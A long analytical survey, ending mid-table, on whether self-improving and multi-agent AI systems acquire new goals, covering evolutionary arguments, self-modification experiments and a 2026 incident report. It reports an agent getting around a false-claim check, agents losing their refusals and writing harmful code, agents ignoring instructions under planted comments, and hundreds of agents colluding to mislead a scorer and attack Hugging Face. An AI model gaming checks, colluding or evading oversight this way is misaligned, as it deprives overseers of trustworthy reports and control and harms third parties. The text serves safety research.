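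Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects to Pope's three conditions. He argues that it doesn't matter whether a developer creates the inner process deliberately, that a factor far below a billion might be enough, and that supervision could be present and still fail. Reproduction has always limited culture, because groups with no children disappear unless they recruit. Monastic communities used to stay small for this reason. Mowshowitz thinks this control has weakened because culture now changes much faster than human generations do.

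He also considers a different history, in which people became capable only gradually, over millions of years, and consciously tried to spread their genes. That would have been reassuring about AI, so the opposite result should be at least a little worrying.

In a comment on the *Response*, Pope replies that evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that training in general tends to lead to sharp left turns, and suppose that this tendency would have made the human case certain. If the human case had a 10% chance of happening without that tendency, the estimate rises from 30% to 81%, and if it had a 50% chance, the estimate rises to 46%. Pope thinks human history would almost certainly have gone the same way without the tendency, so the estimate stays at about 30%. He regards Mowshowitz's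 alternative history as practically impossible.

Pope's reasoning is valid, but it depends on great confidence about why human history went as it did, and Kulveit gives good reasons to doubt that anyone has it. A moderate conclusion is that the human case shows a mind can end up with aims far from those of whatever shaped it, and should slightly raise our estimate of the chance that an AI will. We can't infer from it how often this happens.

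Mowshowitz also doubts that Pope's account of goals is reassuring. He argues that if people's wants depend on the experiences they learn from, an AI's goals will depend on its training data, and laboratories will keep training new systems on new data. Pope replies that a system's goals have to come from its training, so researchers should study that training directly. He points to eight techniques for shaping AI behaviour and eleven advances in capability, and expects none of these advances to stop any of the techniques from working. Mowshowitz objects that the advances all involved systems of roughly similar ability, whereas Soares predicts failure only above some higher level of ability.

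Another difference favours Pope. The apes that natural selection shaped had no concept of fitness, so selection could not have made them want it. A language model learns a great deal from text about what people want before developers start shaping its behaviour, so training can at least build on an existing concept. People who now understand fitness still don't pursue it, as Soares would point out, but their drives formed before they had the concept.

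### Natural selection or domestication

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks gave a different evolutionary argument, which Boudry and Friederich describe and reject. He expects AI systems themselves to undergo natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble the originals. AI systems meet all three, because companies make many of them, abandon the less successful ones and develop the rest further. Natural selection usually produces creatures that protect themselves and gather resources. Hendrycks expects competing companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents, and those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking.

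Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders have produced many obedient and gentle dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Blind selection makes animals selfish, but a breeder can select for the opposite. Biologists usually judge whether a species is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. If AI systems started to copy themselves without human supervision, and the copies varied, they would have "gone feral". Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous.

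Market competition doesn't have to undo this control. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments regulate the industry. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and its makers don't understand its inner workings. But they point out that breeders also worked for centuries without understanding genes.

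Boudry and Friederich's own example of breeders' ignorance shows the limits of their argument. Potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accident, because a dormant gene had become active again. They controlled reproduction the whole time but couldn't see everything they were selecting. A laboratory that selects its systems by test scores may likewise give them goals it never intended. Domestication is a good reason to doubt that AI systems will value survival and reproduction for their own sake, but a much weaker reason to expect no unforeseen goals. Boudry and Friederich also stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, because people may deliberately breed fighting dogs or build AI weapons.

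A system might also pretend to be obedient to pass selection. Boudry and Friederich object that a system must already be selfish to do this, so the pretence can't explain how it became selfish. They are right about the goal's origin, but a system could pick up an unwanted goal from a flaw in its training and then keep it by hiding it from the people who select systems.

Self-improvement further weakens the comparison with domestication. If an AI designed its own successors, people would no longer control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich still wouldn't expect blind selection, because the AI would plan the changes and choose among them. But the successors' traits would then depend on the AI's goals rather than on human preferences.

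The table lists the features of human history that these arguments rely on and compares them with AI training in late 2026.

| Feature the analogy needs | Does it hold for present AI training? |
|---|---|
| The process rewards results, not the wish for those results | Largely. Training often rewards scores or approved answers, which a system can achieve for other reasons |
| The mind has no concept of the target while its drives form | No. Models learn about human wishes from text before developers shape their behaviour |
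| The mind later faces situations unlike those that shaped it | Partly. Systems take on new tasks, but developers can retrain them |
| Nobody corrects the mind's aims along the way | Mostly not. Developers test and change their systems, though they may miss a hidden goal |
| Almost all learning disappears until a new way of keeping it appears | Not for training, since developers keep the weights. Partly for what agents learn during tasks |
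| Minds pick up aims from others besides whatever shaped them first | Partly. Models can learn from other models' writing, but developers can filter it |
| Variants multiply without anyone choosing among them | No. People still decide which systems to copy and release |

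## Experiments with AI agents that change themselves, 2023 to 2026

We can't learn from human history how often self-improvement changes a system's goals, but AI systems that have changed themselves offer more direct evidence. STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues described in 2023, used a language model to improve the code that calls the model. Many later systems run a similar loop, in which the system proposes a change to itself, tests the changed version on a set of tasks, and keeps the change if the score rises. EURISKO also tried out edits to its own rules, but a language model can read a record of its failures and write a new tool to prevent them.

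The experiments differ in what they let the system change: the code around the model, its written instructions, its stored notes or its weights. People can undo a change to the instructions by deleting a file, but a change to the weights is much harder to find.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite would help before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system is a coding agent that edits its own Python code, while the language model inside it stays the same. Each round has five steps:

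1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks, starting with ten and going on to more if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

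Agents with high scores are more likely to become parents, and agents with many working offspring are less likely to. For example, an agent's chance could be proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of working offspring. An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has seven offspring would then get a weight of 5, while one that solves 20% and has one offspring would get 10. The weaker agent would be twice as likely to be chosen because fewer changes to its design have been tried, so its potential is less known. On one of the two benchmarks, the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their parents.

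| Benchmark | Starting agent | Best agent after 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairs to real Python projects) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The improvements were mostly sensible engineering. Later agents could replace a few lines of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and they made several attempts at a task and picked the best. Zhang and colleagues also tested two other versions of the system, one without the archive and one in which the original agent made all the changes. Both did worse than the full system. In the second, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving themselves.

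The gains also carried over to a newer model and between benchmarks, so the system had learned more than how to do well on one test. With the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

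The design assumes that agents better at coding tasks are also better at improving themselves. "Huxley–Gödel Machine", a later paper, questioned this assumption. The agent can't change the language model, the benchmark or the way the system chooses parents.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the system work on a different problem. The language model sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't, and agents were scored on how well they prevented this. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes by getting around the check for false claims without fixing the underlying problem, although its instructions told it to leave the relevant part alone. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

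An agent with a perfect score is a likely parent for later agents, so such a system could spread the trick much as EURISKO favoured H59. People could at least trace this trick to a single edit, because the archive records every change.

### Models that write their own instructions

In Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six language models decided for themselves what counted as an improvement, instead of being scored on a benchmark. Each started with an empty system prompt (the instructions a model reads before every conversation). In each round, the model drafted a new prompt and tested it by talking to a copy of itself that used the draft. It could then adopt the draft, discard it or declare that it had finished.

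Each model ran three times under each of three instructions, for a total of 54 runs. One instruction assigned no goal and said that doing nothing was fine. Another asked the model to make itself happier. The third asked it to make a better version of itself and let it define "better". The table gives the number of runs that the model itself chose to end.

| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Total of 9 |
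|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **All models** | **15 of 18** | **9 of 18** | **7 of 18** | **31 of 54** |

The other 23 runs ended at an outside limit, usually a cap of 20 rounds. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rounds to see whether it would eventually stop, and it didn't. Its prompt stayed at roughly 200 to 300 words, but the wording kept changing. In one round GPT-4o replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic", and called the result a "remarkable evolution" in its notes. Grok-4 added "health literacy" to a list and described this as a genuine step forward. Claude Opus discarded 72% of its drafts, compared with 4% for GPT-4o.

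Salib predicted that AIs would decline to improve themselves for fear of losing their goals. The 31 voluntary stops don't support this prediction, because the instructions allowed Claude to stop, and its usual reason for stopping was that its tests had found nothing to fix.

To check whether the changes were improvements, Stroganov took a sample from the runs that asked for a better version. A model answered the same question under the old prompt and the new one, then judged the two answers with no indication of which prompt had produced each. It judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times.

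| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o contradicted itself in all 20 comparisons, while a judge that picked at random would do so about half the time. It was almost certainly choosing by position, for instance by always picking the first answer. So GPT-4o couldn't tell its versions apart, but an outside judge might have found differences.

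The evidence that GPT-5.1 made itself worse is also weak. If its old and new prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur by chance about 23% of the time. Claude Opus's wins came mostly from its first change, which replaced an empty prompt. Across all five models, though, the first prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons, so that step didn't reliably help.

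None of the models seems to have allowed for chance when comparing two versions. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes and found none in which a model treated its own test as noisy or repeated it for that reason. A system like this can use its whole budget on changes that it wrongly counts as improvements.

### What the models wrote about their values

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared from the first prompt onwards in most of each model's nine runs, and GPT-4o's words for them lasted through all 101 rounds. But in 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt dropped an earlier prompt's words for at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty.

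Stroganov also asked all the models except Gemini-3 Pro, which was no longer available, about their values without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's, so rewriting seems to have brought out values the models already had from training.

The 18 runs with no assigned goal produced 134 prompts, none of which contained words about domination, deception or power-seeking. Words about harm appeared in 3 runs, always in instructions to avoid or refuse it. This is mildly reassuring, because a model free to redesign itself could have written almost anything. But successive prompts from one run are often close copies, so the effective sample size is closer to 18 than to 134. Finding no such words about domination, deception or power-seeking in 18 independent runs is compatible with their appearing in as many as about 15% of runs overall.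 A model might also have a goal that it doesn't write down.

The instruction to become happier led to the strangest results. GPT-5.1 kept adding permissions to feel glad until one prompt reached 2,813 words. Gemini-3 Pro moved between characters such as the Weaver and the Gardener, each of which criticized the one before. Claude Sonnet cut one prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

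Eight of the 18 final prompts about happiness no longer mentioned a user. On average, models named the user in 99% of the prompts they wrote to become better but in only 31% of those they wrote to become happier. Models tended to drop serving users from their prompts once it was no longer part of the assigned goal. The instruction encouraged this by asking for the model's own happiness, "not the user". We don't know whether the models would have become less helpful, because even a model with an eight-word prompt still has all of its training as an assistant.

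The experiment changed prompts but not weights, and it mostly measured words rather than behaviour. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the newest models tested date from late 2025, so none was among the leading models by November 2026. With three runs per condition, one different outcome would move a rate by 33 percentage points. The models may also have had hidden instructions from the companies that run them, which could explain some of the differences.

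### What a value adds or costs

In Stroganov's experiment the models chose their own values, so nobody can separate the effect of a value from the effect of the model that chose it. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, assigned the values instead. An agent based on Claude Opus 5 repeatedly improved a program for solving a task, along with the tools it used. It had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes, each starting from the code saved in the previous one. At the start of every session, the agent read a short statement of values.

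The statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, which arranges values in two opposing pairs. Openness to change opposes conservation, which includes tradition and security. Self-enhancement, such as achievement and power, opposes self-transcendence, which is concern for others and the wider world. Some runs used a one-line statement that the agent had no values, and others used a placebo, a text of similar length about something unrelated. Each statement had ten runs on each of six tasks, which included packing circles into a square and playing the number game 2048.

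Liang and colleagues measured the effects with Cliff's delta:

δ = P(a run with the value scores higher) − P(a run without values scores higher)

If there are no ties, the chance that a run with the value comes out ahead is (1 + δ)/2. The table gives the results for final scores, which the researchers put on a common scale across all six tasks. The last column shows how often a difference in averages at least this large would appear if the labels were assigned to the runs at random.

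| Statement | δ | Chance of beating a run without values | Probability under random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.38 | 69% | under 0.1% |
| Self-enhancement | +0.08 | 54% | 65% |
| Placebo | −0.06 | 47% | 36% |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 | 42% | 4% |
| Conservation | −0.27 | about 37% | 0.3% |

The values also changed what the agents built. Agents given the openness statement wrote programs that were longer and more complex on average, while those given the conservation statement wrote shorter programs that were somewhat easier to maintain. In a polygon-drawing task, every agent with the conservation statement kept a column-based approach, and every agent with the openness statement used a different method.

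These figures are estimates of how much capability a value adds or removes. Scores followed the size and complexity of the programs more closely than they followed running time, computing cost or the number of tests. A value can therefore slow improvement without diverting any resources, because it changes which improvements the agent tries. The earlier model of diversion left out this effect. In the growth equation, it would lower the overall pace, a, while the diverted share, s, stayed at zero.

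If differences like these persisted among competing systems, Bostrom's argument about competition would apply, and cautious values would gradually become less common. But the effect of values on scores varied a great deal between tasks. Self-transcendence had a delta of +0.56 for packing circles and −0.88 for 2048. Values mattered most when the agent had many ways to proceed. When the researchers fixed the central part of the 2048 program and let agents adjust only its settings, the spread between average scores fell by more than half.

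There are also reasons to doubt that the values themselves caused these effects. The openness statement told the agent to prefer bold changes to safe ones, which is close to ordinary advice on how to search for a better program. When Liang and colleagues rewrote it in terms of rules, outcomes or character, scores fell, so the exact wording mattered. The advantage of openness over conservation disappeared with Haiku, a weaker model. Even the placebo, which had nothing to do with the game, lowered scores in 2048.

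On the polygon task, the researchers also let agents revise their own values. The differences in score shrank to about a third of their earlier size, because openness lost ground and conservation gained. Most of the statements became several times longer and turned into advice about the task. The goal-preservation argument predicts that agents with openness as a final goal would have protected it. These agents seem instead to have treated the statements as tools for getting a better score. They weren't especially good at this, or the agents that started with openness would have kept their advantage.

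### Refusals that disappear

A system can become more capable while losing something its score doesn't measure. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this kind of harmful side effect "misevolution". They looked for it in agents that changed their own weights, notes, tools or the order of their steps.

Researchers also tested models whose weights had changed through training on problems the models made themselves. After this training, all of the models avoided harmful answers less often on standard safety tests. The researchers repeated the training for 200 steps on the starting models from two of the methods, measuring safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, so there was no single step at which somebody could have caught the problem. Another agent learned to use a computer by practising on its own failures. Before training, it had refused harmful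 requests and avoided fraudulent websites. Afterwards, it carried out such requests and no longer avoided the websites.

Notes alone could have a similar effect. A coding agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving programming problems and writing down strategies that worked. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code, both with and without access to the notes.

| Response to requests for harmful code | Without notes | With notes |
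|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced working harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The weights were identical in both cases. Perhaps reading so much about completing tasks made the agent more inclined to complete the next one. Giving it equally long notes on an unrelated subject, as in Liang and colleagues' placebo, would help separate the effect of the strategies from that of the extra text.

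In a different experiment, agents read records of past cases and how well each turned out. If refunds had often led to good feedback, for example, a customer-service agent might start offering refunds that nobody requested. Across 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models followed such patterns against the interests of users or owners more than 60% of the time. The researchers wrote these records themselves, so the experiment shows how agents use a misleading memory but doesn't measure how often they would build one. The researchers report similar results when agents collected the records in simulated conversations.

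Agents also created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases, and they failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time. These are overall rates, so they may partly reflect flaws the agents had before they changed themselves.

### Drift towards trained values

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with agents that didn't change themselves. It is a useful comparison because any drift must come from the length of the task or from what the agents read during it.

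Three models, GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, each worked through 12 coding requests in a row, with a file of instructions to favour one value over another, such as speed over security. In some runs, the code contained comments in favour of the opposite preference, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice about legal penalties. The researchers tested three pairs of values in both directions, with ten runs for each combination.

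Drift was much stronger towards security and privacy than away from them. GPT-5 mini mostly kept to instructions that favoured security when comments argued for speed, but when the instructions favoured speed and the comments argued for security, its violation rate reached 100% by the ninth request. GPT-5 mini and Haiku also almost always followed an instruction to export full user records, but abandoned it when comments argued for privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception, and moved away from privacy when comments described the benefits of full records.

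The most likely explanation is that training had given GPT-5 mini and Haiku a preference for security and privacy, and the comments gave them a reason to act on it. But some violations may have been good judgement. An agent that reads about an urgent legal order to anonymise records could reasonably conclude, as a programmer might, that its older instructions are out of date. The danger is that an attacker could exploit this by writing a false notice.

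The effect of time is harder to interpret. Violations often rose over the 12 requests, but by then the agents had also read more comments. Violations sometimes rose even without comments, but a second check, which looked for deliberate violations, didn't confirm these increases, so the agents may just have forgotten the instruction. The researchers also designed the tasks around a choice between two options and tested only values connected with safety.

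### An index of goal drift

A laboratory would like to detect drift automatically while a system is improving itself. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index for this purpose. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds. The tasks were divided equally between programming, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. The index compares each new answer with the first one:

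index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × layout + 0.29 × distribution

Each term measures a difference. To compare meanings, for example, the researchers converted both answers into vectors (lists of numbers) and calculated how much the vectors differed in direction. The distribution term compares a collection of recent answers with the original ones. People labelled a small set of answers as drifting or not, and the researchers used these labels to choose the weights and a warning threshold of 0.44.

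Average drift stayed below the threshold, at 0.32 for programming, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for truthfulness. Scores rose by 18.3%, 16.8% and 3.8% respectively. The programming and mathematics answers broke none of the researchers' constraints, but the truthfulness answers broke them 170 times, most often with made-up claims.

The index measures how much the text has changed, which may have little to do with goals. The two cases below use invented differences.

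| Part of the index | A wrong one-line answer becomes a correct, worked solution | Safe code gains one harmful line |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Vocabulary | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Layout | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Distribution | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| **Index** | **0.48** | **0.04** |

The correction would trigger a warning, but the harmful line would not. Separate checks on the content might catch the line, but only if someone had written one that covered it. If the first answer already served the wrong goal, the index would also reward the system for sticking to it.

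The results are weaker evidence than they look because the system stopped revising an answer when the index passed the threshold, which alone would tend to keep the averages low. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same tasks without safeguards, so nobody can tell how much drift the safeguards prevented. The paper also gives two incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks in which the answers settled.

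### Which of these are new goals

An apparent new goal may be a new instrumental goal, a changed final goal, or a tendency from the original training that has only now appeared. Several of the findings fit none of these.

| Finding | Best description | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Darwin Gödel Machine gets around a check | New means to an old goal | The trick raised the score, which was what the system selected for |
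| Service agents offer refunds that nobody requested | New instrumental goal | In the agents' records, refunds led to good feedback |
| Revised value statements turn into advice about the task | Change in instrumental goals | The agents changed the statements to suit the task |
| The same values keep appearing in self-written prompts | Existing tendencies | The models gave similar values before any rewriting |
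| Coding agents drift towards security and privacy | Existing tendencies | The agents' weights and instructions never changed |
| Prompts about happiness leave out the user | Effect of an assigned goal | The researchers asked for the model's happiness |
| Agents refuse less after training themselves or taking notes | Lost safeguard | The agents obeyed harmful requests but did not seek out harm |
| GPT-4o rewrites its prompt for 101 rounds | Empty change | The wording changed without any improvement that GPT-4o could detect |
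| The Goal Drift Index rises | Unclear | The index measures changes in text |

The lost refusals are the hardest change to classify. They could count as a change in goals if avoiding harm was one of the agent's final goals. But an agent with a new harmful goal would cause harm without being asked, whereas these agents mainly became more obedient. The result may be equally useful to a user with bad intentions. Because the system itself changed, better training at the start, the usual remedy for an old flaw, wouldn't be enough. The laboratory would have to test for refusals after each round and restore them when they weakened.

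GPT-4o's endless rewriting is a clear case of diversion without a new goal. GPT-4o used 385 test conversations in the run while still pursuing its assigned task of making a better version. A usage log would show constant work on self-improvement.

None of the experiments shows a changed final goal, but most couldn't have shown one because they didn't compare saved copies from successive rounds. With the service agents, researchers could stop rewarding refunds and see whether only the later copies kept offering them. The best systems to test are those that train their own weights, like the ones Shao and colleagues tested every ten steps. When the weights stay fixed, any new goal has to come from the code, instructions or notes, where people at least have a chance of reading it.

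## Cultural evolution among AI agents, 2023 to 2026

An agent's notes may come from other agents as well as from its own work. Once agents learn from each other, a goal that no training run rewarded can spread because it attracts learners (the monastery effect). Researchers could look for this effect only in human history while AI systems mostly worked alone, but by 2026 they could also look for it in groups of agents.

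### Why this is no longer an analogy

Cultural evolution needs variation, transmission and selection. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016) points out that, in principle, any system with all three can evolve. Suppose a thousand agents fix software bugs and save their methods in a shared folder. The methods differ, later agents read them, and agents reuse the ones that seem to work. This is literally cultural evolution, even if the agents have little else in common with people. We still need experiments to find out what it produces.

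Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues supplied the usual framework in *Machine culture* (2023). They argue that machines can create new variants, pass them on, or select among them, as a recommender system does when it chooses what people see. People also select among machines. One of their examples is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The quality of professional play had hardly improved since 1950, but it rose suddenly after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's ideas and also developed moves that differed from both AlphaGo's and those of earlier players.

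Researchers have since tested how well people keep what machines discover. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) compared 15 populations that had three machine players in their first generation with 15 made up only of people. Each population had five generations of eight players. Other experiments, described below, studied groups of language models without people.

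Change in such groups may come from learners all altering what they copy in the same direction, as in Nettle's simulated songs, rather than from selection. *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013) argues that natural selection doesn't explain the result in such cases. A language model's changes to a text are far from random, so this warning applies to most of the experiments.

### Texts that settle down

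In the game of telephone, players whisper a message along a line and compare the last version with the first. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) adapted the game for six language models. Each chain started with one of 20 texts written by people, and the model's task was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The study ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of model, task and text, or 1,800 chains in total, and measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

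They then looked for attractors, values towards which texts moved from many different starting points. For each property they fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to the value I/(1 − s), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose I is 0.4 and s is 0.2 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The attractor is then at 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.3, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.58, so both move 80% of the way to the attractor.

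Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and usually fell quickly to almost zero. Attraction was weakest when models had to rephrase a text and strongest when they could continue it freely. Results from a single step could be misleading. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B at first produced less toxic texts than Llama3-8B, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

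The straight line always gives one attractor, but with both Llama 3 models, positivity gathered around two separate values. The calculated attractor may therefore fall at a level of positivity that the chains rarely produced.

These chains also involved no selection, because every text went on to the next model regardless of its quality. The changes came from the models' own tendencies, and additional training moved some attractors. The experiment is good evidence that long chains reveal tendencies that don't show in a single exchange, but not that groups acquire new ones. An instruction that agents passed along and reworded fifty times might change in the same way, though probably less if each agent had to keep its meaning.

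Repeated use can also add order. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), pairs of language models communicated in artificial languages that began with random words and slowly became more regular. In one of them, words for two objects end in "pepi" and words for three end in "pitite".

### Conventions and hidden biases

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied groups that did have a form of selection. In their main experiment, 24 agents running on the same model met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. Nobody told the agents that they belonged to a group or rewarded them for group-wide agreement.

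With three of the four models, the whole group used the same name by the fifteenth round. The fourth, Llama-2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference for them. With only two names, Q and M, agents running on Llama-3.1 developed a bias within three meetings.

| Meeting | Chance of choosing M |
|---|---|
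| First | 50.8% |
| Second | 48.7% |
| Third | 56.3% |

The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable from 50%. The bias came from how agents used their memories. An agent that had failed to match twice, first playing Q against M and then M against Q, switched back to Q 45% of the time. When the letters were exchanged, the agent switched back to M 85% of the time. As agents met others who already preferred M, the difference grew until the whole group used M. A laboratory that tests agents only one at a time, without any history, would miss this bias.

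Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other name. In human experiments, a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Among AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the name. A single bad actor might therefore change a weak convention, but a strong convention might survive even if most of the group opposed it.

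Critics objected that nobody can distinguish such behaviour from data leakage, in which a model repeats material about similar experiments from its training data. Ashery and colleagues responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). Leakage could explain why agents reach agreement, but not so easily why they favour M over Q or why the tipping point varies so much between models. A laboratory would have to deal with the bias whether or not leakage caused it.

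Agents working in pairs score the most points by using the name that everybody else uses, so the group's convention was a by-product of the assigned goal rather than a new final goal. The choice of M was also unforeseen, but it affected only how the agents pursued the assigned goal.

### Tools that outlast their makers

Human culture also builds on earlier work. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) studied agents that forgot everything after each turn but could write to a shared store. Its contents gradually decayed, so text lasted only if the agents kept rewriting it. Across repeated runs, the agents divided up roles, set rules for coordination and wrote increasingly complex myths. More complex myths don't by themselves make the agents more capable.

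*TerraLingua* (2026) reports that agents can build up institutions and inventions over time, but that scale, intelligence and creativity aren't enough. Its agents needed a stable environment, limits on what each could do alone, and reasons to continue. Without the right combination, their societies collapsed or stopped building on earlier work.

SwarmWorld, a project by Pal, Wang and Buehler, tests whether inherited artefacts work. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a summary by a technology research institute, the project places hundreds of initially identical agents in a simulated world. The agents build artefacts from materials and write controllers, small programs that run what they have built. The researchers then remove the agents and expose the artefacts to disturbances the agents had never seen. Success depends on whether each artefact still works in the simulation, so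 an agent can't succeed merely by impressing other agents.

The agents became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators without anyone assigning those roles. Most reuse began when an agent came across an existing artefact, rather than when another agent described it. In Henrich's model, skill disappears when learners copy it badly, but here a later agent could read a controller program and run it again without fully understanding it, much as a cook can prepare manioc safely without knowing about cyanide. Envisioning's *persistent artifact* (2026) distinguishes this from cultural evolution, because the object survives rather than the knowledge. The distinction is less clear for a program that agents can read, because the program also records how to build it.

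The researchers compared these societies with agents that searched alone, keeping the best result of many attempts. The societies produced a wider and more resilient range of technologies, but the lone agents remained competitive in producing the single best artefact. Whether a society of agents speeds up self-improvement may therefore depend on whether progress requires many parts that work together or one outstanding design.

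### Shared aims in the July 2026 incident

None of these experiments gave agents much reason to break rules. The clearest evidence of what a group may do when it has such a reason comes from a failure at OpenAI in which agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them from communicating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined the attack.

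Mistakes in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. At first, agents on the message board mostly asked questions and requested help. Within two days, most messages were about ways to mislead the program that scored the tasks, which would help many agents at once. Wijk and colleagues judged that the main motive for the attack was to understand this scorer rather than to steal answers.

The group also developed a division of labour, with one agent handing out work to many others. Agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, although agents recognised that it was outside their tasks. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong noted that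 at least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious.

The 90% figure probably overstates how readily agents in general would join. Those 533 agents had already spent hours in a group that existed largely to cheat, and the investigators' data left out agents that never took part in the group. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse much of the material.

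Much of the group's work rested on the belief that the scorer would check whether the agents had reached their answers in the intended way, but OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) cites earlier work in which teams of agents spread errors when nobody checked their work centrally. Here the error led hundreds of agents to spend their time getting around a check that didn't exist, which was a large diversion from their tasks even if none of them had a new final goal.

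### New goal or forbidden means

A reader of an investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, or influencing the evaluator, became useful for that. This fits the attempts to mislead the scorer. If training had taught the agents to seek a passing score, they were pursuing an old goal by means that OpenAI had not allowed, much as EURISKO's H59 did.

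It doesn't so easily explain why an agent would give up its own chance of passing. Some of these agents had little to lose, because recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or believed they could no longer pass. But even then, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help. Wijk and colleagues found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers. They could have acquired that inclination in training or from the messages they read.

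To tell these explanations apart, researchers could offer an agent a chance to help when it had nothing to gain. They could test one copy that had read the group's messages and another that hadn't.

| Explanation | Without the messages | After reading the messages |
|---|---|---|
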